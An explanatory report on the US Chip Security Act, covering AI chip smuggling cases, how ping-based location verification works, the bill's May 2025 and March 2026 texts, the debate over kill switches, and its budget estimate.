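# The Chip Security Act: provisions, sponsors and legislative history

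## Chip smuggling and how a chip's location can be checked

The Chip Security Act is a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported AI chips are. Members of both chambers introduced it in May 2025. It is not yet law. In November 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) described it as under negotiation for inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly military policy law to which Congress often attaches other bills. Those talks were still open in early December.

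### What happens after the first sale

The chips are powerful processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run AI models. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them. Sending a restricted chip, or a server containing such chips, to China or Hong Kong requires a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The main limits date from October 2022, and the department tightened them a year later (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). It issued a further rule in November 2026, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

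US law also covers what happens to a chip abroad. Shipping it from one foreign country to another is a *reexport*, and handing it to a new user within one foreign country is an *in-country transfer*. Either can require a license. So a chip that Nvidia lawfully sells to a firm in Malaysia stays under US rules when that firm resells it, and sending it to Shenzhen without a license is a violation even if no American takes part. *Diversion* means moving a chip to a place or user that its authorization does not allow.

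Export controls on chips are hard to enforce. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips are sold. Nvidia sells some directly, but others go to server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, or to a few large distributors, and from there to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended it. They must ask questions if they see warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid finding out, but beyond that they have little reason to learn who ends up with the chips. The foreign reseller is also liable, but BIS would need its records, and perhaps a visit to its premises, to prove a violation.

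BIS has few people to make such visits. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They put the bureau's whole 2024 enforcement budget at $55 million, less than half the price of one smuggled shipment they describe. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

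### The evidence of smuggling

The sponsors first cited press reports. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) presented the bill as a response to reports, some by Reuters, that controlled chips were reaching China. Grunewald and Fist describe a case, reported by the technology news site The Information, that shows the usual method. A company in eastern China wanted to buy about 2,400 Nvidia H100s, at the time Nvidia's most advanced AI chip, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data center so the chips would be there if Nvidia's staff came to check. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

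The second piece of evidence was a congressional inquiry into DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn wide attention in January 2025. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April 2025, announcing it in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, and Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, later co-led the House bill. The committee found that DeepSeek had used thousands of Nvidia chips, according to MLex's *House report says DeepSeek is national security threat* (2025), and it wrote to Nvidia for details of its sales. The committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), alleged that DeepSeek had acquired Nvidia GPUs through shell companies and third-party vendors despite the restrictions. The sponsors cited the report when they introduced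 the bill a month later, in *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025).

The DeepSeek case supports chip tracking less than it seems to. Grunewald and Fist, who favor location checks, write that DeepSeek developed R1 and its predecessor V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first US limits and which Chinese companies could import legally until October 2023. A location check would not have caught a legal purchase. DeepSeek may also have held smuggled chips, but its best-known models are not evidence that it did.

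Supporters of the bill also cite an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, gives the number without a range. It is the median estimate in Grunewald and Fist's working paper, which appeared in June 2025, a month after the bill, and gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI reanalyzed the same model and gave a 90 percent interval of 20,000 to 800,000. In a 2023 paper for CNAS, the same authors had guessed that the total for that year was in the hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands.

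The 140,000 figure is an estimate from a Monte Carlo simulation by Grunewald and Fist, in which a computer draws a random value for each unknown quantity, works out the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible totals. They modeled two smuggling routes. In the first, many small sellers in China get their chips through shell companies abroad. Grunewald and Fist knew of around 70 such sellers from press reports and their own searches of Chinese marketplaces, so they let the number range from 38 to 150, with average sales of 17 to 1,000 chips per seller per month. In the second, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips in bulk and pass some of them on.

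This estimate is rough. By the first route, the total for a year ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips (the two low ends multiplied) to 1.8 million (the two high ends multiplied). The median depends heavily on a guess about how much a typical seller sells. The Wall Street Journal had verified only 25 of the 70 sellers, and Grunewald and Fist think some online listings were probably fake. They present the result as an extrapolation from known cases because better data is lacking, and that seems the right way to read it.

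In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against three men, summarized in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that in 2024 and 2025 the men had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers as if for its own use, and that this company then had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. One of the men, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded an American server maker that the department does not name. Fortune (2026) identified it as Supermicro and reported that the company itself was not accused.

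The $2.5 billion is the value of the purchases, and the department does not claim that all of the servers reached China. It gives a figure for only one period, late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly did. Congress received the bill in those same weeks. The charges are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. A second set of charges, announced in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, concerns an alleged attempt to get chips to China through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN, for *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that its checks had worked in that case and that the buyers got no GPUs from the company.

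In April 2026, Epoch AI used the first indictment in a newer estimate. It estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This total is not comparable with the 140,000 because the unit measures computing power, so a newer chip can count as more than one. Epoch's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 physical chips, which is close to the older figure. But the two estimates are not fully independent, because half of Epoch's model uses the CNAS count of sellers.

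The other half starts from publicly alleged cases, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases: the Supermicro indictment, and press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Epoch then scales up the total to account for unnoticed cases, assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is discovered. It bases that range partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is good evidence that chips reach China in bulk, but the number is uncertain by a factor of five.

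### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate a chip. GPS signals do not reliably reach the inside of a data center, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS recommends timing how long the chip takes to reply instead, a method now usually called *ping-based verification*.

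Each chip holds its own secret cryptographic key in a protected part of the hardware. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied and, because the number is new, that nobody prepared the answer beforehand. The server also measures the round-trip time. It can use its own clock, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

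Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes *t* milliseconds to reach the chip and return, it has traveled at most about 200 × *t* km in total, so the chip is at most about 100 × *t* km away.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 km of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, regardless of its paperwork, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. But it could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The check can therefore rule out China, but it cannot confirm that the chip is in the data center named on the order.

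Real networks are slower than this ideal, but the method still works. IAPS used measured delays to a server in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which allows a distance of up to 933 km and makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allows up to 4,848 km. Both Shanghai and Tokyo are within that range, so the measurement could not rule out China.

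A smuggler can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply or sending it on a detour, but can't make the reply arrive faster than the distance allows. A smuggler could therefore make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Brazil, but not right next to Singapore. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a chip must be nearby to reply quickly, but a slow reply could come from anywhere. IAPS proposes a hard cutoff, after which the chip counts as unverified. Some honest owners will miss the cutoff because connections can be slow even over short distances. IAPS notes that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about as long as the one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far.

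The 200 km figure applies to glass fiber, and a radio or laser link through the air could come close to 300 km per millisecond. In the Singapore example, that would raise the limit to 750 km without changing the conclusion. The difference matters more near the Chinese border, where the margins are small. A private fiber line, which avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, could also mislead a system that estimates positions from typical delays, but the chip would still be within the maximum distance calculated from the speed of light in fiber.

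These checks assume that the key stays in the chip. If a smuggler could copy it out, a cheap computer in Singapore could sign the replies while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Without the key, that computer wouldn't help, because it would have to forward each challenge to the chip and wait for the answer. The servers also need protection. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift a device's apparent position by about 700 km.

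Tests on real hardware suggest that timing measurements can verify a chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports that timing from 167 public measurement servers placed one Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site, rejected all 11 decoys, and located a newer B200 to within 44 km. The scheme recognizes a chip by a physical fingerprint instead of a manufacturer's key. Cost estimates have risen. IAPS estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, whereas Avellar and Grunewald put the servers alone at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is still small compared with the sums involved in a single large smuggling case.

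The bigger weakness is that a chip must be switched on and connected before it can reply, so it cannot be located this way while it sits in a crate or a warehouse. To track chips in transit, US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, a practice that Reuters uncovered and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discusses. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the servers and keep using it. Investigators can infer from the lack of replies that something is wrong, but not where the chip went.

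### Inspections and owners' statements

The older method is to send an inspector to the data center to read the serial numbers and compare them with a list of what should be there. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but labor-intensive, and the Supermicro indictment describes how it can fail. The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of the servers for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. They later used a hair dryer to help move labels and serial-number stickers, and presented some of the same replicas at a Commerce Department inspection, by which time the real servers were in China.

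A timed challenge would have exposed the replicas at once, since a dummy has no key to sign with. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that inspectors have a running chip prove its identity and use serial numbers only as a first screen. Rehman objects to "periodic" inspections because owners who know the date can move things before the auditors arrive. Inspection by live video saves the travel, but the footage could be faked. Another alternative to a visit is to pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, which would be hard to do from the wrong country.

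The cheapest check is an *attestation*, in which the company states where its chips are and is held responsible if the statement is false. (Engineers also use the word for a chip's cryptographic proof of identity.) This gives a company with a reputation and American business to lose some reason to tell the truth, but it does very little to deter a shell company, which smugglers can set up online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. The Supermicro defendants allegedly produced false papers of this kind to show that the Southeast Asian buyer was the final user. Even so, the bill as it stood in November 2026 would accept inspections, attestations or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

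*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the options and recommends pings as the routine check, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It warns that the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. It also recommends making a single body, whether BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even as chips change hands. A ping showing that a chip is within 500 km of Singapore is useful only to someone who knows whether the chip is supposed to be there.

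## The bill as introduced in May 2025

The Chip Security Act began as two nearly identical bills. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, on 8 May, and it went to the Banking Committee. Some accounts, including The Hill's *Cotton unveils legislation requiring location verification for advanced AI chip exports*, give the date as 9 May, the Friday Cotton posted about it on X. The House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447, followed on 15 May and went to the Foreign Affairs Committee. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six others: John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Rick Crawford, Ted Lieu, Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer.

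### Who backed it, and why

The eight House sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats, and the party split stayed nearly even for months. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a page on a site that tracks legislation, Huizenga had 27 cosponsors by early October 2025, 14 of them Republicans. Eight of the next nine to join were Republicans, bringing the total to 22 Republicans and 14 Democrats by May 2026.

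Cotton introduced the bill without cosponsors. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined on 20 May 2025, and by late June 2026 PolicyRisk listed 21 Senate cosponsors, 12 Republicans and 9 Democrats. More than half had signed on since April 2026, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. The cosponsors range politically from Josh Hawley to Elizabeth Warren.

The sponsors mainly argued that smugglers were evading the export controls and that the technology to catch them already existed. Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that much of this technology was already built into Nvidia's products. The same article reported that Google tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centers. Google's task is easier because it controls the buildings and has no reason to falsify the locations,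 while an export check has to work on owners who may be trying to defeat it.

They also argued that tracking would let the United States sell more chips abroad. In the week Cotton introduced the bill, the Trump administration confirmed that it would repeal the Biden-era AI diffusion rule, which capped chip sales to most countries outside a group of 18 allies and partners. Cotton said in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025) that with better security the country could safely "continue to expand access to U.S. technology". AI Frontiers suggested that location checks might ease sales to "swing states", countries on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

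The bill's opening statement of opinion, which has no legal force, makes the same argument and refers to "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partners. The binding text is much more limited. Commerce would have to send Congress any recommendations it had for looser controls, but that clause covers only products that meet further security requirements, which Commerce had yet to develop, so it excludes chips that have only a location check.

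### The location requirement

The bill identifies chips by their Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes on the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. It covers chips in class 3A090 and computers in class 4A090, the main classes for advanced AI hardware. It also covers 3A001.z and 4A003.z, which apply to products that belong to other classes but reach the same performance. The bill includes successor classes, so Commerce could not exempt a chip just by renumbering its class.

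The May text has no exemption for consumer hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes one from a later draft.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require every covered product to have "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer. An owner abroad who bought chips before the rule took effect could therefore keep using them unchanged, but would have to add the mechanism before reselling them.

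The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and the bill names no preferred method. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, interprets this in *The Chip Security Act* (2025) as leaving room for on-site inspections. That interpretation does not easily fit the May wording, which requires a product to be "outfitted" with the mechanism before it ships, whereas an inspector would visit afterward. Subsequent drafts named inspections explicitly.

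Whether 180 days is enough depends on the method. Critics cited by CSIS say major changes to a chip's design and manufacture take two to three years. But timing a chip's replies may need only a software or firmware update. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a working demonstration that a small team built on an Nvidia H100 in a few weeks, using existing software. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months, which is the whole period.

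The bill limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, which should prevent the department from requiring new hardware on the bill's schedule. Commerce decides what counts as appropriate, and the bill sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify how often chips must be checked.

### Reporting a diverted chip

Anyone with a license or other authorization to export, reexport or transfer a covered product would have to report certain problems to the head of BIS. The duty begins when the holder obtains "credible information" of any of the following:

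- the product is somewhere other than the location given in the license application;
- someone has diverted it to a user other than the one in the application;
- someone has tampered with it or tried to, for example by disabling or spoofing the location check.

Commerce would have 180 days to put this duty in place too. The license application would serve as the record of where a chip should be. This would work less well for an authorization that involves no application. A seller who needed no authorization would have no duty to report.

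The bill would also give Commerce the option to verify a product's ownership and location abroad "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". Commerce could also keep a register of covered products, with the location and current user of each, and require license holders to supply the information for the register.

In a November 2025 statement, Moolenaar cited a new indictment over chips allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand as proof that the country needed the bill (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025). Suppose the bill's rules are in force. An American server builder gets a license to send a server to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and ships it with a working location check. The buyer turns out to be a shell company, and some months later the server is in Shenzhen.

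The reporting rule requires a server's builder to act only once it learns of a possible diversion. For example, if a technician in Shenzhen asks for a replacement part and gives the server's serial number, the builder has credible information that the server is in the wrong place and probably in the hands of the wrong user. The builder must then report to BIS "promptly", but the bill doesn't specify a number of days.

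If the server had merely stopped responding to location checks, the builder's obligations would be less clear. The cause could be innocent, such as a power cut, and the bill neither defines "credible" nor requires the builder to investigate.

The duty to report would fall on the builder, the American firm with the most to lose. The shell company would have to report only if it held its own authorization, which a smuggler is unlikely to have sought. If Nvidia sold the chips to the builder inside the United States, it would not be the license holder for this shipment.

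Once BIS has the report, it may try to establish where the server is and who owns it, enter the result in the register, and demand more information from the builder, but it doesn't have to do any of this. The bill adds no penalties and no power to recover the server or switch it off. BIS would pursue the smuggling under existing law. The report would give it a lead, perhaps much earlier than it would otherwise have had one.

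### The study of further mechanisms

The location check was the first stage. Within a year of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to study whether chips should carry additional mechanisms. The Senate bill requires Commerce to do the study with the Defense Department, while the House bill leaves it to Commerce alone.

The study would have to examine ways to stop people tampering with chips, as well as "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. It would also cover "workload verification", which means checking what sort of computing a chip is doing, such as whether it is helping to train a large AI model. Commerce could add any other method that might prevent unauthorized use.

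For each method, Commerce would have to assess the cost, the effect on the chip's performance and the risk of new security flaws, and weigh them against the expected gains in compliance and in catching smugglers. It would also have to judge how easily someone could defeat the method and estimate what doing so on a large scale would cost. The large-scale estimate matters because a method that costs $100 to defeat on one chip may still be worthwhile if defeating it on 10,000 chips requires a laboratory.

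Commerce would report the results to Congress within the same year, in a public document with a classified annex if needed. If it found any mechanism appropriate, it would have to require that mechanism within two years of finishing the study. Cotton's office said the timetable was longer because developing a new generation of chips takes years.

Congress would not vote again before such a mandate took effect. The bill does not define "appropriate". Commerce must analyze new security flaws, but the bill does not forbid it from requiring a mechanism that has them. The study's permitted aims include any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary of Commerce considers appropriate, which is very broad for a bill about smuggling.

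A separate series of reviews would keep the rules current. The first would be due within two years of enactment, and others would follow annually for three years. Each would assess newly developed mechanisms and whether they should supplement or replace those from the study. The review reports would include the recommendations for looser export controls.

### Backdoors and kill switches

The study clause gave the bill's opponents their best argument, because disabling a smuggled chip is one obvious way to "modify the functionality" of it. The May text does not, however, mention backdoors (hidden ways into a system), kill switches (means of disabling a device remotely) or geofencing (making a device stop or slow down outside a permitted area).

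The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a group that has long opposed backdoors in encryption, argued that under this clause manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch on their products. An attacker who learned to trigger it could disable chips in hospitals or power systems along with the smuggled ones. The group also warned that, because American and allied buyers use the same chips, a flaw in the location check might reveal where sensitive government or military machines are.

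The group overstates what the bill would do, since the clause orders a study and leaves the decision to Commerce. Still, its suspicion was reasonable. Ten days before the House bill appeared, Foster had told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting up. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published two weeks after the bill's introduction, Foster (2025) still favored time-limited licenses for chips. Such a license would act much like a kill switch, because the chip would stop working when the license ran out, even if nobody sent it a signal.

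The group's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in that access mechanism, and only one commercial phone used the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a point-by-point defense of the bill, replies that Clipper existed to let the government read private messages, whereas timing a chip's replies reveals nothing about the data on it. This is a good answer for location checks, but it does not cover workload verification, which would reveal something about what a chip is doing.

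On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The regulator claimed that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Its statement, which TRT World (2025) quotes in English, also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking on exported chips.

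Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. The bill could not have led to one, because it had not had a committee vote. But the episode supports a commercial objection to the bill, because a proposal in Congress was enough to give a foreign government a reason, or a pretext, to question American chips. CSIS argues that rivals could gain customers by offering products without such ties to Washington.

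Nvidia set out its position in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The statement does not name the Chip Security Act. Almost all of it concerns remote shutdown and secret access, and it contains very little argument against a location check.

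Nvidia rejected the comparison with "find my phone", writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this sentence in the bill's defense but omits the first word, "optional", although the bill would make the feature compulsory. User control is also a problem for supporters, because the more control users have over the check, the more easily a smuggler could turn it off.

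According to the same defense of the bill, location data would stay with companies unless they had a diversion to report. The system could work that way, but the May text does not guarantee it. Commerce could verify locations itself and keep a register of every covered chip. The bill's instruction to "prioritize confidentiality" and its duty to analyze new security flaws apply only to the additional mechanisms, not to the location check that Commerce would have to impose within 180 days.

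Later drafts give supporters a firmer reply to concerns about kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" them and quotes a clause that is not in either bill as introduced. The clause appears in a draft replacement for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) dated 15 July 2025, and relettering in that draft suggests that a slightly earlier one may have included it too. Three days after the date of that draft, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the bill called for no GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. That was true of what the bill required, but the official text still directed Commerce to study changing how smuggled chips work.

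The clause also would not prohibit Commerce from mandating a kill switch. In late August, Huizenga included a clean version of the clause in a draft amendment to the defense bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). Under that version, the law could not be read as *requiring* Commerce to demand mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or undermine its cybersecurity.

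The other changes in that draft probably matter as much. It removed workload verification and the modification of smuggled chips from the list of things to study. Commerce could still examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use, and would still have to mandate whatever improvements it identified. A determined Secretary might try to use that authority to require a kill switch, but it would be much harder to argue that Congress had invited it.

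By 2026 the industry's objection had shifted. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which presents the case of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, accepts that companies may have "valid commercial reasons" to verify where chips are. It objects to a government mandate on the grounds that this would create the impression of growing US control over American AI products and push customers elsewhere. A clause about kill switches can't do much to answer that objection, because the bill's purpose is tracking, and the Chinese regulator had complained about tracking as well as remote shutdown.

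## The version passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, includes a recommendation that federal agencies "explore" using location verification features on advanced AI chips to keep the chips out of countries of concern. Two of the bill's sponsors cited the plan in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Huizenga said that the bill "directly supports" the plan's recommendations, and Moolenaar said that it advances the plan "by implementing location verification".

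The plan and the bill have the same aim, but the plan calls for exploring location checks, which an agency could then decide against, while the bill says Commerce "shall require" a check by a fixed date. The plan is therefore good evidence that the White House was interested in location checks, but not that it wanted Congress to mandate them. Huizenga also credited the administration's "technical assistance", but agencies often give that on bills they have not endorsed.

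### From the July draft to the vote

The rewriting of the bill had begun before the plan came out. The draft substitute of 15 July 2025, which contained the clause on kill switches, also changed what a chip would need. The May text had required exporters to "outfit" each chip with a mechanism. In the draft, a mechanism had to "secure" the chip, and it could be any of these:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
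- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips;
- ping-based checks against a trusted server;
- anything else that Commerce finds can establish a chip's location "with significant confidence".

A company could use the certification option only if Commerce first determined that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips and operates them itself. This requirement would exclude shell companies. An American cloud company with its own data center in Malaysia could qualify, but an American server builder that sells its machines to a Malaysian buyer could not, because it gives up control when it sells them.

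The draft also stated that the law could not be read as directing Commerce to mandate location hardware or to cover chips that companies do not market for AI data centers. The law would not apply to a firm that only manufactures chips to another company's design, as Taiwan's TSMC does for Nvidia.

A stranger addition would require Commerce to assess each year how foreign AI chips compared with American ones. It would also let Commerce issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. If that rule failed to deal with a large enough supply of foreign chips, Commerce could waive any requirement of the bill after giving Congress seven days' notice. Lawmakers presumably worried that buyers who disliked tracking would turn to a supplier such as Huawei. At least the annual assessment was still in the bill in March 2026, according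 to *Action Alert* (2026), a summary by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

The committee passed the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged the Supermicro co-founder. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the bill new urgency. It also described a voice vote, but Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* gave a count of 42-0.

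Members who wanted more chip exports to China and members who wanted fewer could both vote for a location check, which helps explain the unanimous vote. In January the administration had begun to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to some licensed buyers in China, and Congress was arguing about how far such sales should go. A location check does not settle that argument. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said that "if we're going to export advanced AI chips", the country needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them.

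### What the new text would do

Rehman quotes the main provisions of the committee version. They differ from the May text as follows.

| Provision | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What a chip needs | A built-in mechanism that verifies its location | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether it has gone to a "destination of concern" |
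| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The mechanism's failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip |
| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | One year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
| Adopting the study's results | Commerce "shall" require what it finds appropriate | Commerce "may" require it |

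If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to require the first checks. Rehman thinks this is far too slow given the pace of AI, and assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. But the one-year limit was already in the July draft, and it is more realistic than 180 days. Avellar and Grunewald chose the methods on their list partly because companies and regulators could put them in place in about a year. The deadlines are also maximums, so Commerce could act sooner.

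The more important change is to what the bill requires of chips. A mechanism now only has to determine whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern. Ping-based verification suits this narrower requirement because it can show that a chip is not in China, although it cannot confirm that the chip is in a particular building.

The committee version's main requirement is narrower than the May text and can miss a change of user within the same country. If a Malaysian buyer handed its servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary nearby, the May text would have required a license holder who learned of the transfer to report it, because the servers had a new user. Under the committee version's main requirement, the servers would not have gone to a destination of concern, and a mechanism that checks only location would not flag the transfer. Other export rules might still forbid it.

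The new text also requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". Under that wording, companies would not have to meet an impossible standard, but a reluctant Commerce Department could accept weak verification.

### Audits that owners can see coming

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for a "periodic" audit, and the committee version does not resolve this. "Periodic" does not have to mean at regular intervals, but it does not mean random either. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones because sites can prepare for inspections they expect.

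Inspections can also fail because chips are moved afterward. A February 2026 paper by the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, and GeoComply, a company that sells location technology, cites a report by The Information on how DeepSeek obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to that report, someone installed the chips in data centers outside China, waited for the server companies to inspect them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. The inspectors would have seen real chips in the right place. A second visit would have found them missing, but by then they could have been running in China for months.

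Nothing in the text Rehman quotes stops Commerce from fixing this. The bill leaves the strength of the check almost entirely to the rule Commerce writes. Commerce chooses which mechanisms to accept, so it could require unannounced visits at short intervals, or accept audits only where a chip cannot answer pings.

### When silence becomes a reason to report

The May text left it unclear whether a builder had to report a server that merely stopped responding. Under the committee version's new reporting duty, a lack of response counts as a failure to confirm that the server is still outside China, which must be reported unless someone can restore the check within a "reasonable time". Smugglers could no longer avoid a report just by unplugging the server from the network.

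How quickly BIS receives a report would depend on the verification method, so two companies could obey the same rule and warn BIS at very different times. A chip that must answer a daily ping can fail the check within a day of being moved. If an auditor visits once a year, a chip moved a week after a visit may not fail a check for 51 weeks.

The new duty would also produce false alarms, because data centers lose power, networks fail and owners retire old machines. If 500,000 exported chips were subject to checks and one percent missed them in a given month for innocent reasons, BIS would receive reports on 5,000 chips that nobody had smuggled. The time allowed for repairs would reduce that number but give smugglers more time before BIS was alerted. The passage Rehman quotes does not specify who must make the report, so this too would have to be settled in the rule.

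### A slower and weaker second stage

The committee version gives Commerce two years to study further mechanisms, then up to two more in which it "may" require mechanisms based on the results. A bill enacted in December 2026 might not lead to stronger mechanisms until December 2030, if at all. The wording suggests that this permission could lapse after those two years, although Commerce would probably look for other authority if it wanted to act later.

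This is a real concession to opponents, who feared in 2025 that a study ordered by Congress would lead to a mandate for intrusive technology. The department could now decline to impose new mechanisms. Supporters lose the guarantee that better checks will eventually replace the first ones.

The committee's version also kept the optional register of chips. Rehman thinks Commerce should be required to maintain it, both to enforce the export rules now and to help verify a future AI treaty. The first reason is strong, because a failed check means little without a record of where the chip belongs.

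### The budget estimate

On 1 May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the committee version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). CBO assumed that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the rules, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The bill does not provide this money, so Congress would have to appropriate it separately.

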